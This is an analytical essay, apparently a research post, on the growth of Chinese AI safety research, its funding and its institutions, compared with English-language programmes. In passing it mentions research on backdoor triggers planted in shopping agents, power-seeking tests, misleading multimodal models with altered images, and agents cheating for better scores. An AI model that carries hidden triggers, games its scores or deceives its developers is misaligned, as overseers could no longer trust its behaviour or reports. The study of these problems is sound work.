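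One conversation suggests that some researchers enter AI safety by another route. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, describes talking in July 2026 to a professor who had published extensively on AI safety. Labenz asked whether colleagues read "AI 2027" or compared their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The professor said they did neither, called "AI 2027" too political, and asked whether Americans really talked like that. The professor may have been partly cautious in front of a foreign visitor, but had apparently built a career in the field without the material that reached so many WeChat readers.

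### What the paper counts measure

Concordia AI's count of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety begins in April 2023. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives the rules for inclusion. Chinese authors must have contributed substantially to the paper or preprint, and it must study a frontier model, usually a large language model or an AI model for scientific research. Concordia AI left out many relevant papers on smaller models to keep the dataset clear.

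The rules also cover many topics besides loss of control. Alignment was the largest category in 2024, but papers on watermarking AI-written text and detecting deepfakes also counted, as did a study in which researchers from Peking University and WeChat's own AI team planted hidden triggers in shopping agents. Other papers were closer to the worries Hinton raised in Beijing, such as a Tianjin University test for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" in language models.

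The later figures come from Concordia AI's July 2026 edition, as reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

| Period | Papers a month | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months to about October 2023 | 6 on average | |
| Half-year before May 2024 | Nearly 15 on average | 2.5 times |
| June 2025 | About 36 | 2.4 times |
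| April 2026 | 57 | 1.6 times |

Between early 2024 and April 2026, the monthly number grew by a factor of about 3.8, doubling roughly every 13 or 14 months. The rise from 36 to 57 is a 58% increase in ten months, or about 74% a year.

That last rate is uncertain because it compares two single months. Even if papers appeared at random around a steady average of 36, about a third of months would have fewer than 30 or more than 42. By the same reasoning, the underlying average for April 2026 was probably around 50 to 65, so growth between the two months could have been anywhere from 20% to over 100%. Researchers also tend to release papers around conference deadlines, which makes single months even less reliable. The increase since 2023 is far too large for these effects to explain.

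Whether safety is gaining ground within Chinese AI research depends on how fast all Chinese AI papers grew over the same period, and EconoTimes doesn't give that figure. Stanford's yearly AI Index is an obvious place to look, since it tracks research and development worldwide, according to Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026). Safety's share would have doubled if all Chinese AI papers had grown 1.9 times since early 2024, and stayed the same if they had grown 3.8 times, as safety papers did. The fairest comparison would be with papers on large models, because Concordia AI counts few others, and large-model papers have probably grown much faster than AI papers in general.

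Concordia AI also counts "key" research groups. In 2024, a group qualified if one of its members was among the last two or three authors on at least three papers in the dataset. Authors in those positions are usually the senior people who guided the work. Eleven groups met this standard, down from 13 in October 2023, when the bar was lower. The 2026 edition lists 28 groups, 20 of them at universities.

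If Concordia AI kept the three-paper rule, part of this increase comes from existing groups publishing enough papers to qualify. For example, a group whose professor supervised two safety papers in the year before the 2024 edition and three in the year before the 2026 edition would be new to the list even if its members were the same. A group listed as Chinese may also do its research outside China. ByteDance made the 2024 list for research by its staff in the United States.

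The number of papers is also an imprecise guide to the number of researchers. To get a sense of scale, suppose each paper has three student authors and each student works on two papers a year. These figures are invented, but under them the field would have 270 students at 15 papers a month and 1,026 at 57. A programme that brought in 50 students who would otherwise have worked on something else would be a great success, yet it would account for less than 7% of the increase. An effect that small would not be noticeable in the national count, so the count can't show whether outreach succeeded or failed.

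### Other reasons for the growth

The boom in language models probably explains more of the increase than anything else, partly because Concordia AI's dataset excludes research on small models. A group that worked out how to fool small image-recognition systems in 2021 would not have been counted. The dataset does include researchers at Tsinghua and the company RealAI who tried to mislead GPT-4V and Google's Bard with altered images, although the basic question was an old one. Many researchers may have been counted as working on "frontier AI safety" only because they moved to newer models.

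The boom also brought in more students. Tsinghua planned to enrol about 150 in a new school focused on AI in 2025, according to China Daily (2025). If a small, constant fraction of AI students choose safety, their number will rise with enrolment.

Supervisors' choices also matter, because doctoral students usually work on something close to their professor's interests. In eight of the 11 groups on the 2024 list, at least one senior safety author had won or been considered for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or ranked in the top 2% of the field by citations. These were established scientists who had turned to safety. That year's new entries included Tsinghua's natural language processing laboratory and a computer vision laboratory at Peking University. Judging by their names, both started with other subjects.

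Outreach could still have an effect, but the most important listener might be a professor. If Hinton's 2023 talk persuaded one professor in the hall to take up alignment, that professor could assign the topic to students for the next 20 years. A survey of those students wouldn't show the talk's effect if they had never watched a safety forum themselves.

State support is another explanation. Shanghai AI Laboratory's main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry, and safety is not its stated focus, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. Yet it co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers in the 2026 edition. At April's rate, that is nearly six papers a month, about as many as the whole country produced per month in mid-2023. The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences also leads a dedicated AI safety laboratory in Beijing, with Peking University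 and Beijing Normal University as partners, according to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. A laboratory like this can give students a research topic and a place to work whether or not they have read anything on WeChat.

The timing makes regulation a weaker explanation for the early growth. On 25 April 2025, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, held its first study session on AI in seven years, as Concordia AI reported in *AI Safety in China #20*. By then the number of papers had been rising for well over a year. In March 2026, a new working group on AI safety at the national standards body held its first meeting, chaired by Zhou Bowen, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. On 2 April, ten government bodies issued rules requiring universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees,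 according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. These rules were too new to have prompted more than a few of that month's 57 papers. They could do more for jobs, since people will have to review projects and test models.

It is hard to tell from the timing of papers whether outreach led to them. The first jump in papers came a few months after the 2023 forum in Beijing, about when projects inspired by the forum would have produced papers. But it also came within about a year of ChatGPT's release and around the time of the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain.

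### The hub at Tsinghua

A couple of days before WAIC 2026, Tsinghua's College of AI launched an AI safety hub. It plans to pay for its students to spend time at safety hubs abroad and to bring researchers from other countries to Beijing for residencies, opportunities that articles and livestreams cannot offer. According to The Cognitive Revolution, speakers at the launch repeatedly named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) as what they wanted to become. Both are shared workplaces where safety researchers from different organizations meet. Labenz, who attended the full-day launch, recalled that the organizers had counted about 16 such places worldwide and wanted theirs to join the top tier.

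The hub's Chinese name is 清智人工智能安全枢纽, roughly the Qingzhi AI Safety Hub. On 21 July, Tsinghua University listed the launch and an international academic symposium in its news. According to its profile, Tsinghua's College of AI opened in April 2024 under Andrew Yao, who had spoken at the 2023 Beijing forum. One of the hub's five founding board members is a European professor who is taking a post at Tsinghua.

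For a student, the most useful part may be the contacts. Researchers at the launch showed the logos of Apollo Research, METR, Palisade Research and the UK AI Security Institute on their slides to credit earlier work or inspiration. A student who has only read about these organizations could meet some of their staff during a stay in London or Berkeley and come back with a co-author. This would help students who have learned the basics and need people to work with, a stage at which a reading group usually can't help.

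The hub is too new to have had much effect on published research, and the count had already reached 57 papers a month before it opened. It also starts with students who have unusually good prospects. A Tsinghua student can already take a course in alignment and approach several well-known supervisors. The same money might make more difference to a student at a provincial university with no safety group, though Labenz doesn't report whether one could apply. A useful early sign would be how many funded students are still working on safety a year after they return.

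Tsinghua also has a separate hub with the United Nations University, which is easy to confuse with this one. According to CAST, China's national science association, that hub plans to offer a dual master's degree and internships in AI governance to prepare students for careers at the UN and similar bodies. Its students would have a clearer route from training to a job than most technical students have, but the work would be in governance rather than technical research.

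### Jobs and money

Nick Corvino argued in a ChinaTalk essay on 5 October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China are held back by having "basically no money". According to EconoTimes, he blamed limited philanthropy and a shortage of established full-time roles, and thought that the rules on nonprofit activity favour work inside existing institutions. Ten days later Concordia AI, which publishes the field's main Chinese newsletter, listed "AI safety funding" among the subjects of its Brief #30.

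China has plenty of charitable money overall. Donations to social organizations and Red Cross bodies came to an estimated 151 billion yuan in 2023, and 14.6 billion of that went to scientific research. These figures come from a Tsinghua institute and the firm Yishan Data, as reported by EconoTimes, and they don't show how much went to AI safety. One per cent of the research money would be 146 million yuan, enough to pay for nearly 490 researchers for a year at an assumed 300,000 yuan each.

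Companies provided about 77% of all the donations and individuals about 22%. A safety group looking for Chinese donors would therefore mostly be asking companies, but some of the richest technology companies build the models that the group wants to criticize. A 2023 amendment to the Charity Law also says that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party, so charities have to work within political constraints.

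Foreign donors face the Overseas NGO Law. It gives a foreign nonprofit two ways to work in China, and one that uses neither may not run or finance activities there. It can register a representative office, which makes sense only for an organization that plans to stay. Otherwise it can file a temporary activity through a Chinese partner. Suppose a London foundation without a Chinese office wants to pay eight students in Beijing for three months of alignment research:

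1. The foundation finds a Chinese partner, such as a university, that is willing to take responsibility for the project.
2. They file the project as a temporary activity through the partner.
3. The foundation sends the money to the partner's bank account.
4. The partner pays for the project and accounts for the foundation's money separately from its own.

This is manageable for a professor with access to a finance office. It is much harder for four recent graduates without an institution, because they would first have to persuade one to act as the partner. The law therefore supports Corvino's point about established institutions. A foreign group may find it simpler to invite a Chinese student to London and pay for the stay, which is close to what the Tsinghua hub wants to do from the Chinese side.

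The hub is a partial exception to Corvino's account, because some donor was apparently willing to pay for AI safety in Beijing. The hub's organizers said the money came from neither the government nor the university, and Labenz guessed it was philanthropic. But the money went to a college at one of China's most prestigious universities, where an independent researcher could not simply apply for a share.

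Parts of the field clearly have funding, despite the phrase "basically no money", because the field produces 57 papers a month. At the 20 university groups, the money presumably comes from a mixture of state grants, university funds and company contracts. Doctoral students in these groups don't need philanthropic funding. The shortage matters most to people who can't find an interested supervisor, and to those who have finished a degree and want to continue outside a university. If each of the 28 groups took two new safety students a year, there would be 56 places in the country. A single popular article could attract more applicants than that, in which case better outreach would mainly increase the number of people rejected.

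Companies could hire some of the graduates. The same issue of Concordia AI's newsletter covered a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. How much this helps depends on what the department does, because a company's *anquan* staff may work mainly on data protection or forbidden content. Job advertisements could show which kind of work a company is hiring for. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, June 2026) used such advertisements to work out what Chinese AI companies were trying to do. Someone could search the same kind of data each year for jobs involving alignment, model testing and loss of control.

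### A study that could settle the question

The easiest useful study would be a survey of Chinese researchers who write frontier safety papers. At April's rate, they produce about 680 papers a year, and Concordia AI already has a list. A researcher could ask every first author how they came to work on the subject and who chose the topic. These questions should come before any mention of WeChat or conferences, because people who see a list of events tend to remember attending them. Supervisors should get the same questions, in case a talk persuaded a professor who then recruited the students. Somebody other than Concordia AI should run the survey, since authors who hope to speak at its forums may overstate its influence.

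Such a survey would still depend on memory, and it would miss everyone who became interested and then gave up. A lottery could solve both problems. If an online alignment course had 200 good applicants for 100 places, the organizers could draw names at random. Accepted and rejected applicants would then be alike on average in talent and prior interest, so any later difference between them would be due to the course or to chance. Three years later, the organizers would check how many in each half had joined a safety group, published a paper that met Concordia AI's rules, or taken a safety job.

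Two rounds of the course would provide enough applicants to detect a large effect. If 20% of the applicants who won the draw went into AI safety, compared with 10% of those who lost, a study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the course raised the share only from 5% to 7.5%, the study would need nearly 1,500 people in each group, or 15 rounds.

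Articles and livestreams need a different study design, because anyone can open them and each one probably changes very few careers. An organizer could choose 60 computer science departments that have no safety group, pick 30 at random, and pay a student society in each of those to screen the next safety forum and hold a discussion afterwards. Students in the other 30 could still watch the forum on their phones, so the comparison would measure the effect of the local event. The organizer could then track theses, papers and applications from all 60 departments.

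The results would also show where additional money should go. If the course makes no difference and most first authors say that a supervisor gave them the topic, Concordia AI would do better to hold small workshops for professors. If the course doubles the number of students who start safety research but most of them leave the field after their degrees, the money should go to researchers' salaries.

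## How this differs from English-language field-building

A student who reads English well can get into AI safety without a professor's help. English-language nonprofits run introductory courses, research training, discussion forums and shared offices, and private donors pay for much of this work. China has very few organizations of this kind.

### From a free course to a desk in Berkeley

Many people start with BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, 400 people took its first AI safety course in 2022, and it trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. It has now trained more than 10,000 people in total, though some studied biosecurity instead. Its free online courses take 25 to 40 hours each. It also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into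 the field.

People who want to do research can then apply to MATS, which pairs them with experienced researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and around 120 got offers, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions. MATS says fellows in summer 2027 will receive $19,200, plus $24,000 for computing and free housing and food. In its call for autumn 2026, MATS also welcomed technical researchers with no machine learning experience if they could show that they reason well.

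Much of the English-language discussion happens on LessWrong and the more technical AI Alignment Forum, which anyone can read. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs both, said in its December 2025 fundraising appeal that in 2017 an outsider needed more than 200 hours to understand alignment from public material, if it was possible at all. By 2020, it said, many people could do so by spending 20 to 30 hours on the best posts. LessWrong had almost twice as many users in 2025 as in 2024.

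Shared offices bring some of these people together. At Constellation in Berkeley, visiting fellows spend three to six months working alongside more than 100 researchers and staff, according to *Visiting Fellow*, an advertisement for the programme. Its London counterpart, LISA, houses Apollo Research, BlueDot, several training programmes and researchers from more than 50 other organizations and universities, so newcomers can meet possible employers there. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) reports a grant to LISA of about $1.6 million for general support in March 2025.

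### What the alumni figures are worth

BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course, which would be 2,500 people if the rate held for all 10,000 alumni. Its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, said on BlueDot Impact's blog in October 2026 that only two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well. BlueDot can hardly have supplied the whole field, so either "impactful" must cover many other jobs or far fewer than 10,000 people count as graduates.

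MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Constellation reports in *Astra Fellowship* that over 80% of the first group from Astra, its five-month fellowship, now work full-time in AI safety.

These numbers are impressive, but surveys can easily make them look even better. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied. In the MATS analysis, which breaks down 106 of the replies by cohort, about 95% of respondents worked at an AI safety organization. Part of the gap between 95% and 75% is probably because successful alumni are more willing to answer. The categories are also loose. All 18 respondents from one recent cohort supposedly worked at a leading AI company, and 17 of them also at a safety organization.

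Alumni in the survey most often said they had gained better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). A good WeChat article or lecture can help someone start learning the skills, but it can't provide a mentor's reference.

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, checked 17 English-language programmes, including BlueDot, MATS and Astra, for *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026). None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. In an earlier MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have joined without any stipend, and Thomas-Walters suspects that such keen people would probably have entered alignment research anyway.

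Even if a programme gets someone a job, the field gains less if the employer would otherwise have hired somebody equally good. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026 alone, which is close to Erwan's figure for everyone working in the field. English-language organizations may therefore soon have many more trained people than places for them, a problem that a successful Chinese article could also create.

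Thomas-Walters proposes comparing the last applicants a programme accepted with the best it rejected. The two groups should be about equally promising, so a large difference in their careers eighteen months later would suggest the programme had helped. Most programmes are too small to do this alone and would have to pool their data, but they already have the application scores. The comparison would cost much less than a lottery for places, and no strong candidate would lose a place to chance.

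Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly tries to help talented people progress faster, including those who would eventually have made the same progress without it. Kidd pointed to an older survey in which 78% of alumni thought they might not, or probably would not, have produced their publication without the programme. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, a large donor, had examined MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. So better evidence may exist, but a Chinese university deciding whether to copy MATS can't see it.

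China has even less to go on. Nobody has published figures on what became of the students who took Peking University's alignment course.

### Professors instead of nonprofits

| | English-language route | Chinese route |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Nonprofits, company researchers and independent writers | Professors, state-backed institutes and Concordia AI |
| Where discussion happens | Open forums and shared offices | WeChat, conferences and university groups |
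| How a newcomer can answer back | Post or comment on LessWrong, under a pen name if they like | Comment under an article, subject to the account owner's review, or ask a speaker in person |
| Which risks get most attention | Loss of control, mass deaths, permanent authoritarian rule | Loss of control, misuse, unreliable agents, harm to minors |
| Who supplies the first job | A nonprofit or AI company, often after a fellowship | Usually a university group, sometimes a company |

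Nathan Labenz thinks the first row explains most of the others. After two weeks in China in July 2026, he said on The Cognitive Revolution that an American with an odd idea about AI needs to convince only one wealthy patron. Chinese nonprofits need more official approval, and most provide conventional, uncontroversial services. Universities therefore do much of the work that nonprofits do in America. He thinks Chinese universities took up AI safety faster than American universities but more slowly than American nonprofits.

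Labenz doesn't speak Chinese, kept his sources anonymous, and did not get into some of the frankest meetings because people were wary of a podcaster. Still, the list of organizations that publish and teach on the subject in China supports his account, with the obvious exception of Concordia AI.

Career academics tend to talk about risk differently. Labenz heard less speculation in China than in California and more about reliability, child protection, and what happens when agents act on their own. The professor who called "AI 2027" "too political" explained that its story of US-China rivalry might scare people off discussing it. In Berkeley, the same scenario can bring newcomers into the field, and in English it has had more than 9 million views, according to Lightcone Infrastructure, which built its website.

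The two sides still share many worries. Before the 2023 summit in Britain, BAAI gave the summit's British organizers a presentation that covered AI systems that copy themselves and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Matt Clifford, one of those organizers, said the risks people raised in China were extremely similar to those in a LessWrong post. Labenz met senior staff at a large Chinese technology company who insisted they cared about such catastrophes.

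The two clearer differences concern authoritarianism and open-weight models. Constellation names the "lock-in of large-scale authoritarian regimes" as one of three global catastrophes it wants to prevent, a subject that Chinese organizations can discuss only in the abstract. American researchers usually ask what the most dangerous person could do with an open-weight model once it is public. According to Labenz, Chinese regulators concentrate on the company that offers a service to users, partly because few individuals can run the largest models themselves. Students who learn about safety from Chinese regulations may therefore hear less about the risks of releasing a model that cannot be recalled.

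Chinese students can also join English-language programs. BlueDot's courses are online, and MATS pays for travel and a US visa. But students would have to study in English. ML4Good, for example, teaches all its short bootcamps of about 20 people in English, even though it planned to add one in East Asia. Students who get a fellowship would also spend several months in Berkeley or London, and some might well stay abroad.

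### Concordia AI's two audiences

Concordia AI writes for both Chinese and English readers. Its English newsletter had over 1,000 subscribers in April 2026, according to a copy of the sign-up page on Longterm Wiki, while the Chinese account's following is unknown.

The newsletter's first issue described its subject as China's role in reducing AI risks, especially extreme ones. The 12 items that Concordia AI published between late May and the end of October 2026 fit that description. Four of their headings mention talks between China and the US. Other items cover Chinese export controls, the safety of open-weight models, and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from cheating for better scores, but none of the 12 introduces alignment to beginners.

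This newsletter is for people who already care about AI safety and want to know what China is doing about it. A thousand readers may be enough if some work at the right companies. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Concordia AI briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026 and met technology companies in New York and Washington. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said that American researchers especially wanted to know whether China would slow down if the US did.

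Concordia AI's Chinese readers have different needs from its English-language readers. They can read Chinese policy for themselves, but may not know why a model would deceive its developers or where to study the problem. Without a list of the Chinese account's articles, it is unclear how far the account meets these needs.

The English newsletter also has more freedom because it is on Substack rather than WeChat. On 23 September, nine days after the foreign ministry's remark about "fearmongering", it listed "Pacing the Frontier" among its subjects, apparently a reference to Dario Amodei's proposals. A WeChat account would have had to be more careful.

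Far more information about AI safety flows into China than out of it. The technology company Labenz visited has an AI agent that reads the American debate and writes a daily report on it. Labenz knew of nothing comparable that follows the Chinese debate for English speakers, and found no English-language coverage of the launch of Tsinghua's safety hub. Much of the information available in English comes from a newsletter with 1,000 subscribers.

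### An old complaint about Chinese field-building

Foreigners and Chinese people with ties abroad have tried to bring the English-language approach to China. Lao Mein (2023), in the LessWrong post *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, thought they had failed, and wrote that after more than five years of these efforts, "I see no field." Lao Mein looked through Chinese forums on AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and found that most members were expatriates or lived abroad and most posts were in English.

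In a second post the following month, *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, Lao Mein guessed that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates and effective altruists. Fewer than ten worked on technical alignment.

Lao Mein argued that presenting the work as altruism puts off the engineers the field needs, because many Chinese people see volunteering and giving to charity as naive. Coworkers who talked with Lao Mein about AI risk found it interesting and said they might switch jobs if a company paid well. Lao Mein's solution was to "overpay researchers and have them tell their friends", perhaps starting with interpretability, which other scientists would recognize as serious research.

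One commenter replied that the first post had "~0 evidence" and asked for links to Chinese newspapers or other sources. Another had recently talked about AI safety in an interview with the magazine 三联生活周刊 (Sanlian Life Week). The interview had more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments, and a few readers got in touch afterwards. That was better evidence of interest than anything in the post, though a few messages is a tiny response to 100,000 views. A third commenter said that a team of about ten people had been doing the work for years with too little money and too few staff, so slow progress did not prove the approach wrong.

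A commenter on the second post argued that the language barrier explained almost everything and that Chinese readers would be about as receptive as Western ones once they heard the arguments. "AI 2027" later drew many Chinese readers, which gave this view some support.

The job estimate is now badly out of date, since Concordia AI lists 28 key research groups. It was probably too low even in May 2023, because the list already had 13 groups that October, and research groups take longer than five months to form. Lao Mein had searched the forums where an English speaker would expect to find safety researchers, but the professors weren't there. Three years later, Labenz similarly warned that Americans who go to China looking for people like themselves may not find any.

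Lao Mein also doubted that China would join a treaty restricting AI. The two governments began an official dialogue on AI in May 2026, as Concordia AI reported, though talks are far from a treaty.

The argument about altruism has held up better, though perhaps only because nobody has tested it properly. Concordia AI calls itself a social enterprise, and Chinese professors can present alignment as computer science. BlueDot, by contrast, billed its October interview with Erwan as being about "his journey to altruism". A Chinese organizer could easily compare the two approaches by advertising one reading group under two descriptions, one about helping humanity and one about an unsolved technical problem, and counting the sign-ups for each. Some people are also being paid, as Lao Mein advised, though mostly by universities and companies and probably not lavishly.

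### Fewer critics, more professors

Labenz sees the missing nonprofits as a real weakness. Almost nobody took AI safety seriously at first, but a few donors kept it going in America until events made it look more sensible. A researcher who depends on the state for grants and promotion has good reason to avoid ideas that sound strange, and even more reason to avoid criticizing the government or a company that works closely with it.

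Labenz asked repeatedly whether anyone in China was trying to base an AI's character on Confucian thought, much as Anthropic has written a constitution for Claude, and found no one who was. One professor told him that they were all engineers, and perhaps knew less about traditional philosophy than any earlier generation in China. An American with that idea could look for a donor, but a young lecturer in Beijing would probably be better off writing another paper on model testing.

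But English-language organizations also depend on AI companies and donors. MATS fellows often learn from staff at the companies whose models they study, and BlueDot tells applicants that those companies recruit its alumni. Donors can also withdraw their support. Lightcone said that many institutions that once funded it had stopped or cut back because of political or institutional constraints, and it expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. A Chinese alignment professor with a permanent post and a supply of doctoral students does not face that risk every year.

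Academic standing also helps persuade people. Labenz heard that some people in China see AI safety as a Western plot to slow the country down, though he met nobody who believed it. An engineer with that suspicion is more likely to listen to a professor at Peking University than to a foundation in California. The professor can also set an exam on the subject, which gets the attention of students who would never read a forum.

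The Chinese arrangement is probably better at turning good students into researchers, but worse at revealing when everyone is working on the wrong problem. It is also much harder on people outside the universities. Most first jobs are in university groups, so a single rejection can keep someone out. In 2023, Lao Mein wanted to start in AI safety immediately, but had completed only one semester of graduate study and had just been refused admission to a university degree. BlueDot's courses and grants are meant for people in that position, as long as their English is good enough.
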